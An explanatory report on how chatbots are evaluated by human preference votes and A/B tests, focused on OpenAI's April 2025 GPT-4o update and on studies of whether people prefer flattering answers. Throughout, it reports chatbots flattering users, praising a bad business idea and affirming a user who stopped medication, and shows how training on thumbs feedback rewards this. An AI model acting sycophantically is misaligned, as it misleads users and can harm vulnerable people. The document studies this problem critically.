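# Preference-based evaluation of chatbots: why side-by-side human comparisons miss some behaviour problems

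## What is a side-by-side comparison, and how does it enter a release decision?

Preference-based evaluation means judging chatbots by asking people which answers they like. In the most common form, the side-by-side comparison, a person sees two models' answers to the same message and says which is better. Developers use the results when choosing between versions of a chatbot, and public websites use them to rank models from competing companies.

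Side-by-side comparison suits questions that have no single right answer, which make up much of what people ask a chatbot. But people can like an answer that flatters or misleads them, so a model that gives such answers may win the comparison.

### One comparison, from message to vote

Suppose a woman plans to leave her job and open a café. She pastes her budget, which has no line for rent, into a chatbot and asks for an opinion of the plan. Two models answer, and she sees their answers side by side, labelled A and B. Answer A calls the plan inspiring and the budget thorough. Answer B points out the missing rent and estimates that the café would lose money every month once she pays it. She votes for the answer she prefers.

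The best-known public site for such votes is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, which by its own account started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any message, and the site picks two models and hides their names until the visitor has voted. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, so a company's reputation cannot sway the result directly. A visitor who cannot decide can continue the conversation with both models, or press "tie" or "both are bad", according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

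Irrelevant factors can still influence votes when the models' names are hidden. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes favoured the model on the left, so Arena added a correction to its ranking calculation.

The café owner's vote is recorded as a win for A or B. If she chose A, nobody can tell from the vote alone whether she overlooked the rent or just enjoyed the praise.

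### From votes to a win rate and a ranking

Suppose 100 people compare a new model with an old one. The new model gets 44 votes, the old one gets 36, and 20 people call a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, excluding ties, so the new model's win rate is 44 out of 80, or 55%. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) calls the distance between a win rate and 50% the preference margin, δ. Here δ is 0.05, or five percentage points. Lee also warns that when a test fails to separate a win rate from 50%, people often misread the result as showing that the two models are equal. The models may still differ, and the test may have had too few votes to detect it.

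With hundreds of models, a table of separate win rates becomes hard to read, and many pairs will have met rarely or never. Ranking sites therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It gives every chatbot *i* a single strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

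A computer then searches for the set of strengths that makes the votes people actually cast most probable. Most sites convert the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks models by the objects they design, gives the conversion as:

$$R_i = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta_i \qquad P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

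On this scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The starting value of 1,000 is arbitrary, so only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. The 55% win rate gives odds of 55 to 45, or about 1.22. The base-10 logarithm of those odds is 0.087, and multiplying it by 400 gives a gap of about 35 points.

The result depends on how ties are counted. Leaderboards usually keep them, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes the standard practice of splitting each tie into two half-weight wins, one for each model. By that rule the new model scores 54 out of 100 instead of 44 out of 80, and its lead shrinks from 35 points to about 28, even though the raters' judgments are the same.

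The Bradley-Terry model also predicts results for pairs that voters never compared. If the new model beats the old one 55% of the time, and the old one beats a third model 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.22 × 1.5 = 1.83) and the new model should beat the third about 65% of the time. This reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. A chatbot that is excellent at programming and poor at health advice gets one overall strength, which depends on how often voters asked about each subject.

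Until December 2023, Arena calculated its rankings with the chess method, which updates ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. That makes sense for players who improve or decline, but most of the chatbots on the site were fixed versions. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explained that the Bradley-Terry model gave more stable ratings because it ignores the order of the votes.

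Gaps at the top of such a ranking can be very small. On 22 November 2026, the text ranking published by Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon in second place. By the formula above, a seven-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 51%. The tenth model was 26 points behind the leader and should win about 46 of every 100 decisive comparisons between the two.

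### Four kinds of preference data

Discussions of "user preference" often run together four sources of data that developers collect in different ways.

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | A choice between two answers, sometimes with ratings of separate qualities | What happens after the session, when a person acts on the advice |
| Public voting sites | A volunteer's choice between two anonymous answers to a message of their own | People who never visit the site, and usually the reason for the vote |
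| A/B tests | Differences in ratings and usage between users who get the new model and users who keep the old one | The answer that the other model would have given, and whether heavier use did the user any good |
| Thumbs feedback | A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer or conversation | Any comparison, and the opinion of users who press neither button |

Paid studies can collect more than a single choice. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, has people talk to two anonymised models about a subject they choose. They then compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, and name an overall winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports 50,769 decisive votes from 23,707 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, collected through June 2026. In about 17% of the decisive votes that Prolific analysed, at least one of the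 four ratings favoured the model the person didn't choose overall. For example, somebody might trust one model more and still pick the other. In a win rate, that vote counts the same as one from a person who found the winner better in every respect.

Arena's voters, by contrast, are unpaid. Arena argues that this produces good votes because people judge their own questions out of interest. The argument has some force because the café owner knows better than a hired rater what she wanted from the answer, but she also has more reason to enjoy the praise.

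A/B tests cause the most confusion because they can include the other kinds of data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns together when it tries a new model on a small share of its users. If each user sees only one model's answers, a favourable result means that the group with the new model gave better ratings or used the product more, and those users may not have compared any answers.

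Developers also use human preferences to train chatbots. They first train a preference model on human choices to predict which answer people would prefer. This model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, with a score for each answer instead of a strength for each chatbot. The chatbot then writes answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The same kind of human judgement can therefore shape a chatbot and later serve as evidence that the chatbot is good.

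### Why developers ask for preferences at all

A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't check comments on a business plan or help with a difficult letter in the same way. One of the main reasons Chiang and colleagues gave for building their public site was that, for many complex tasks, a definitive correct answer is hard to establish and sometimes doesn't exist. They also noted that fixed sets of test questions can leak into training data, after which a good score may reflect memory. Visitors to the site, by contrast, supply new questions every day.

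Asking for a choice is also easier than asking for a grade. One person's seven out of ten may be another's five, so evaluators cannot simply pool the scores, and Chiang and colleagues thought it difficult to hold a large crowd to a consistent marking scheme. Almost anybody can say which of two answers they prefer, and they weigh accuracy, tone, length and relevance without being told how much each should count. In Prolific's data, a single underlying factor accounted for 65% of the variation across five ratings. Prolific interprets this factor as a general sense of which model the person preferred, which suggests that people do judge answers as a whole.

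This helps a developer learn which model people find more useful, but it can hide a particular fault the developer needs to know about, because a serious error and a pleasant tone go into the same judgement and can cancel out.

### The other checks before a release

A release check is any test whose result can stop or delay a model's release. OpenAI's May 2025 account shows where preferences fit among a large developer's tests. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts, without live users, to measure things like mathematics, programming and personality. In hands-on expert testing, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to the model at length and look for anything that seems wrong. Safety evaluations cover dangerous uses and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. If the model still looks like an improvement, OpenAI runs a small A/B test.

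The safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI wrote that tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception served more to track progress than to block releases. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering, the company promised to give such problems more weight.

Public votes can enter the decision even earlier. Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let a developer test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant, unless the developer withdraws it, and reports the results privately. The developer can then release the variant voters liked best.

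Such a process may fail to catch a behaviour problem, which is a way of answering that recurs across many conversations and that the developer's own standards reject, whether or not users dislike it. Sycophancy, the behaviour problem most often discussed in connection with preferences, means agreeing with, praising or validating users beyond what the facts or their interests support. Answer A to the café owner is sycophantic because the missing rent makes its praise for the budget false. The same praise would have been fine for a sound budget. OpenAI described its April 2025 update as not only flattering users but also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

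### Liked more, or acceptable

A vote for answer A shows that a person liked it more than answer B. A release check has to establish whether A is acceptable, and the vote can't show that, because the person could have preferred A whether both answers were good or both were bad.

Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" button makes it possible to distinguish which answer a voter prefers from whether the voter finds either one good enough. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe a voter who prefers the answer they perceive as better, but rejects both if that answer falls below a quality threshold. The researchers examined 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models whose versions had not changed. For fourteen pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in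 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

The data do not include the text of the messages, so the researchers could adjust for harder questions only through labels such as language, subject and difficulty. Some of the rise in rejections may come from changes that those labels miss. Whatever the cause, voters rejected both models in the same pairs more often while their preferences between them held steady, so a developer who tracked only the win rate would have missed the change.

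Progress in the rankings also does not show that voters find the answers acceptable. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

Even when voters can choose "both are bad", they judge by their own standard, which may differ from the developer's. The café owner who is delighted with answer A has no reason to choose that option. Rejecting the answer requires someone who notices that it leaves out the rent and has the authority to treat that as a fault.

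## How did a flattering version of ChatGPT pass its tests in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT even though some of its own testers sensed that something was wrong with it. It flattered users so obviously that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. Before its release, the new version had passed a series of tests, including a trial with real users. OpenAI later published a fairly detailed account of those tests, but included very few numbers.

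### From release to withdrawal

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account of the episode.

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes to the way it responds" and describes the model as better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reports that OpenAI published no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify.

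Users soon posted screenshots. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes one in which ChatGPT called a joke business selling excrement on a stick "genius" and suggested investing $30,000. When another user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). VentureBeat noted that at least one person who posted such an exchange was only pretending to have delusions. The screenshots therefore show that the model could write such replies, but not how often it sent them to people who were ill.

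OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. This was quick but did not change the model itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin suggested that nobody can simply switch off sycophancy once training has made a model sycophantic. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first, and paying users followed on Tuesday.

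### The suspected causes in training

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its chatbots to give high-scoring answers. The scores come from several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

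An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores the answer praising the café owner's plan (A) at 0.5 and the answer warning about the rent (B) at 0.8. The thumbs signal scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.4. Two separate changes to the training each move 20% of the total weight from the primary signal to the thumbs signal.

| Answer | Neither change | One change | Both changes |
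|---|---|---|---|
| A, the praise | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| B, the missing rent | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

With either change alone, the training still favours the warning, but with both it favours the praise. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would have no reason to reject either.

OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. The chatbot's memory and its system message may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI has published no experiment that separates these possible causes.

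The thumbs signal is still the most plausible cause, because it is easy to see how it would reward flattery. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that people press thumbs-down in frustration, but it is less obvious who regularly presses thumbs-up. He suspects that thumbs-up ratings partly reward answers designed to keep people engaged. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as ChatGPT users do when they rate their own conversations.

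User preferences had shaped GPT-4o in other ways too. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes training on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. According to a passage the blogger ziyunli quotes from the report, early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. They did well with users, however, so engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

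### What each check found

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI ran before releases tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made that research part of its release process. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions on sycophancy that the company could have used.

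OpenAI gave no separate safety results for this update. It normally runs its safety checks before an A/B test, so the model presumably passed them. But those checks dealt mostly with malicious users, rather than people who want an honest opinion of, say, a business plan. OpenAI reserved red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, for its most advanced models and risky new products, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle.

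In hands-on testing, some experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI later concluded that the test lacked the signals needed to measure sycophancy in enough detail. An average over all users can also hide a problem that occurs only in some kinds of conversation. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate, in which case the users who liked it were right about their own conversations.

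### The decision to launch

OpenAI had to decide whether to trust good test results or the vague doubts of a few experienced testers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". It wrote that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measurements.

OpenAI's choice to release the update despite testers' unease was harder to avoid than it looks in hindsight. Lambert notes that models often seem odd and that it can be very hard to say what is off about them, so a company that held back a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would seldom release anything. He estimates that OpenAI had roughly hundreds of signals to check, and AI researchers learn to trust measurements over gut feelings.

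The number of good scores meant less than it seemed to. A test that can't detect flattery gives the same result whether or not the model flatters people, and running more tests of that kind doesn't help. The testers' unease was almost the only evidence OpenAI had about whether the model was flattering people.

OpenAI had released an update on similar grounds before. In August 2024, it told users that it had changed GPT-4o to a version they "tend to prefer". It said it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem.

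The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and in late 2025 reported a sharper disagreement over the April update. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version labelled "HH" internally became the favourite in A/B tests because its users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did its own vibe check, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved the release anyway.

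This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement about its hands-on testing. The company may have meant only that sycophancy was not on the list of things testers had to look for. If the Times is right, the missing test was not OpenAI's only problem, because managers overruled the responsible team after it had correctly identified the fault.

The two accounts also suggest different motives. According to The Decoder's summary, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Lambert, writing months before the investigation appeared, thought the episode was a simple error in training and evaluation. People who trained chatbot behaviour at several companies had given him the impression that they weren't thinking about how to keep users coming back. Both accounts could be true, because the people who train a model and the managers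 who approve its release may have different goals.

### How much of this was side-by-side comparison?

The April case is weaker evidence that people vote for flattery than is often assumed. OpenAI's A/B results combined side-by-side preferences with thumbs feedback and usage, and the company did not publish separate figures for each. It also did not disclose how many users took part, how long the test ran or what result would have counted as a failure.

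The new model may have won its side-by-side comparisons easily, or it may have tied or even lost them while more frequent use and more thumbs-up ratings made the overall result favourable. The Times's account suggests that the result came from usage, since return visits made HH the favourite. The case shows that OpenAI got no clear warning from a set of user measures that included side-by-side comparisons, and that it took the favourable result as a reason to launch. It does not show that the comparisons alone would have passed the flattering model. To find out whether people choose flattering answers when they see an alternative, researchers have to test that choice alone.

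Outsiders can't settle the matter by repeating the test. Neowin reported that developers could not access the update through OpenAI's API when it came out. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that OpenAI's latest fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, five months before the update. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

It is also uncertain how far the rollback solved the problem. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but according to The Decoder it was the March version, which had its own sycophancy problems.

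### What OpenAI promised to change

In its two posts, OpenAI promised changes to both its training and its release process. The main ones were to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one, even when A/B results look good
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally
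- give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations
- revise the use of feedback in training so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily, and adjust training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy

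The first promise matters most for the April decision. OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", which would include an expert's sense that something is off. If that rule had been in force, the testers' doubts could have been enough to delay the update.

OpenAI's promise about feedback is less reassuring. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, because the café owner may value the praise less once the rent is due. But a person may remain satisfied with a chatbot that confirms their delusions for months. OpenAI also did not promise to stop using thumbs feedback as a reward signal.

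OpenAI also did not explain how the new rules would work in practice, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether they were followed. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. It listed several open questions, including who had authorised the April release and what score a model needed to pass.

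## Do people prefer answers that flatter them?

When two answers are otherwise equally good, people tend to prefer the more flattering one, but in most studies the preference is modest. It is stronger when the other answer tells them they are wrong. People usually choose the less flattering answer when it is more useful.

### Early evidence from recorded votes

The best-known early analysis used votes that people had already cast. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which paid raters had chosen the more helpful answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots, had used such data to train preference models. OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was better written and which agreed more with the user's views.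 The researchers then used these labels to predict the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α measures how much the feature affects the choice. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the votes held back for testing, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data did.

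No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an answer with one advantage over an otherwise equal rival would win at most about 56% of the time. Agreement with the user's views consistently had one of the largest effects, although an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

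Sharma and colleagues then tested whether people prefer a true answer to one that agrees with them. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Each message had two answers, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

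The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the answers did not flatter them, and they probably made mistakes because they failed to spot the error. The preference model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes, scoring the flattering answer above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time.

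### When the user is right

The 2023 analysis of votes did not distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. To address this, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time in a check on 299 examples. The researchers, most of them at Meta, applied it to the Anthropic data, to votes from Chatbot Arena and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries.

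| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Win rate of the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out pairs in which both answers agreed equally with the user. Much of the preference was for agreement that the user deserved. For example, when users made valid factual claims, people chose the agreeable answer about 14 percentage points more often than the other one in both the Anthropic and the Arena data.

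The exception was moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. On Arena, the preferred answer was more often the agreeable one, by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 points in the Anthropic data. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The Arena figure may rest on far fewer votes than the overall averages, since any category with more than 100 examples was reported. Still, it suggests that the average can hide a stronger preference for flattery in the conversations where flattery does the most harm. Arena's voters also judge answers to their own messages, whereas Anthropic's raters had to imagine they had written the request.

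### How people rate a flattering adviser

The most detailed evidence on personal advice comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first tested 11 models on requests for advice, descriptions of harmful actions and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers chose only Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models included GPT-4o, so these rates describe an older generation of chatbots.

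The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table compares people who received sycophantic answers with those who received critical ones.

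| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also rated the sycophantic adviser 6 to 9% higher on trust and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. Some described it as "objective" or "fair".

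Sycophantic answers influenced people's judgement about as much in a machine-like tone as in a friendly one, so friendliness did not explain the effect. People rated the same answers lower when they were labelled as AI-written, but the answers influenced them just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result from 2,800 people who chatted with a sycophantic model, some of whom saw a banner warning about sycophancy. A rater who has learned to distrust flattery may therefore rate a flattering answer lower and still become more convinced of being right.

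Each participant in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated only one kind of answer, so nobody compared answers side by side. The results are closer to ratings from an A/B test, where each user also sees only one model. They are good evidence that a flattering model could do well in such a test, but weaker evidence that people would choose its answers over critical ones if they saw both.

### Flattery or the absence of criticism?

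Participants got either a sycophantic answer or one that disapproved of what they had done. The higher ratings for sycophantic answers could therefore mean that people like flattery, or just that they dislike criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, explaining that participants often read supposedly neutral answers as implicit approval.

Published criticism has focused on a different comparison, between chatbots and humans. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences. Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), a blog post that quotes the exchange, reports two of Meng's objections. The first is that online commenters may not represent how people talk to each other in real life, where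 they also flatter. The second is that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right human comparison depends on whether people treat a chatbot as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider. They had compared chatbots with strangers who had no stake in the conflict, and their finding that chatbots flatter more than humans do held when they replaced Reddit users with crowdworkers. They wrote that they did not know whether it would hold against the advice of friends. This dispute affects that finding but has little bearing on the three experiments, which compared one AI answer with another.

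Two other experiments, reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), help to separate flattery from the absence of criticism. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline with no special instructions. In one experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions. In the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline.

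The baseline was already fairly sycophantic, which may be why more sycophancy brought no visible gain. Each experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could also have missed a small gain. Still, the versions differed greatly in reliability, and the ratings did not reflect this. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer on a test of common misconceptions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants did not see that test, and their own tasks, policy debates and feedback on an email, gave them little chance to discover the problem.

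In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but the two scored about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. So people like flattery itself, not only the absence of criticism.

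The harm looks less certain with a neutral comparison. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so the results do not contradict each other. But part of the effect in the *Science* experiments may have come from the critical answers, which could have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice.

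### When people can choose

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people hold short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and then name the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, when an even split would have given it a third. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

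This is close to a side-by-side comparison, but the researchers designed the three chatbots to differ only in how they responded to people's views, and everyone talked about a personal situation. Real chatbots differ in many other ways, and people ask them about many other things. Prolific's HUMAINE study shows how much flattery matters under those more varied conditions.

HUMAINE's participants choose their own subject and send each message to both models at once, for at least three turns. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes an earlier round with 28 models, in which participants earned £9 an hour and software checked for low effort. Participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. Most people evidently saw no difference in trustworthiness during a short chat and picked a winner for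 other reasons.

In the run through June 2026, which covered 51 models, a language model also scored each conversation for features such as effectiveness, length and sycophancy. Prolific found that wins by a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering were 2.49 times as common as wins by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering.

That ratio is reassuring, but it covers only some of the votes. According to Prolific, the share of comparisons decided by surface appeal has grown from 6.6% towards 9%. If these are its second kind of win, the two kinds together make up only about a quarter of all decisive votes. In the rest, one answer may have been both more effective and more flattering, or the two answers may have been about equal.

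Sycophancy helped answers win, though less than effectiveness did. Winning answers were also slightly more concise on average, and participants complained about "walls of text" even from models they chose.

### What an odds ratio of 1.12 means

Prolific reports the advantage as an odds ratio, the number by which a feature multiplies an answer's odds of winning. Those odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so an answer that wins half the time has odds of 1. Prolific measures the ratio for a difference of one standard deviation in the feature between the two answers, roughly the size of a typical gap.

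Across all votes, the odds ratio for sycophancy was 1.33. After Prolific adjusted for the overall strength of the models, it fell to 1.12. For two evenly matched answers, these figures translate into win rates as follows:

$$\frac{1.33}{1 + 1.33} \approx 57\% \qquad \frac{1.12}{1 + 1.12} \approx 53\%$$

The adjusted preference margin δ is about three percentage points. Effectiveness had an adjusted odds ratio of 1.28, which gives a win rate of 56%.

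The adjustment matters because a flattering model may win for reasons unrelated to flattery. Prolific attributes about 60% of the unadjusted effect to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. This is puzzling because weak models lose more often. If they were the flattering ones, the unadjusted votes should understate the benefit of flattery, and the adjustment should raise the odds ratio. Instead, the odds ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.12. That would make more sense if the popular models were somewhat more flattering on average, but Prolific also says that the models that rely on flattery rank near the bottom.

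We should also treat 1.12 as a low estimate because it is adjusted for model popularity. If flattery is part of what makes a model popular, the adjustment removes some of flattery's effect. A developer comparing two whole models cares about the removed part too.

### Why a small preference can matter in training

A margin of three points has little effect on a ranking. On Arena's scale, an odds ratio of 1.12 equals about 20 rating points, but only for a model whose every answer is one standard deviation more flattering than its opponent's. Flattery varies less between models' averages than between single answers. A model that was a fifth of a standard deviation more flattering on average would gain about four rating points. If every developer's models became more flattering at the same rate, the rating gaps between them would not change.

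Training can turn the same small preference into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual objective: raise the preference model's score while limiting how far the chatbot moves from its original behaviour. A number, β, sets the strength of that limit. In theory, the best solution multiplies the original probability π₀ of each answer *y* to a message *x* by a factor that depends on its score *r*:

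$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a chatbot can give the café owner two equally useful answers, one more flattering than the other, and at first gives each half the time. If the preference model has learned an odds ratio of 1.12, its scores for the two answers differ by the natural logarithm of 1.12, or 0.113. Training then multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 1.12 to the power of 1/β. The chatbot gives that answer 53% of the time with β at 1, 76% with β at 0.1, and 91% with β at 0.05. If the preference model had learned the unadjusted ratio of 1.33, the share would be about 95% even with β at 0.1.

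Training amplifies the preference for flattery, but it amplifies the stronger preference for useful answers in the same way. By this calculation, flattery should dominate mainly where the answers are about equally useful. Prolific expects such ties to become more common as models become more alike, but it has so far found no sign that newer models are more sycophantic.

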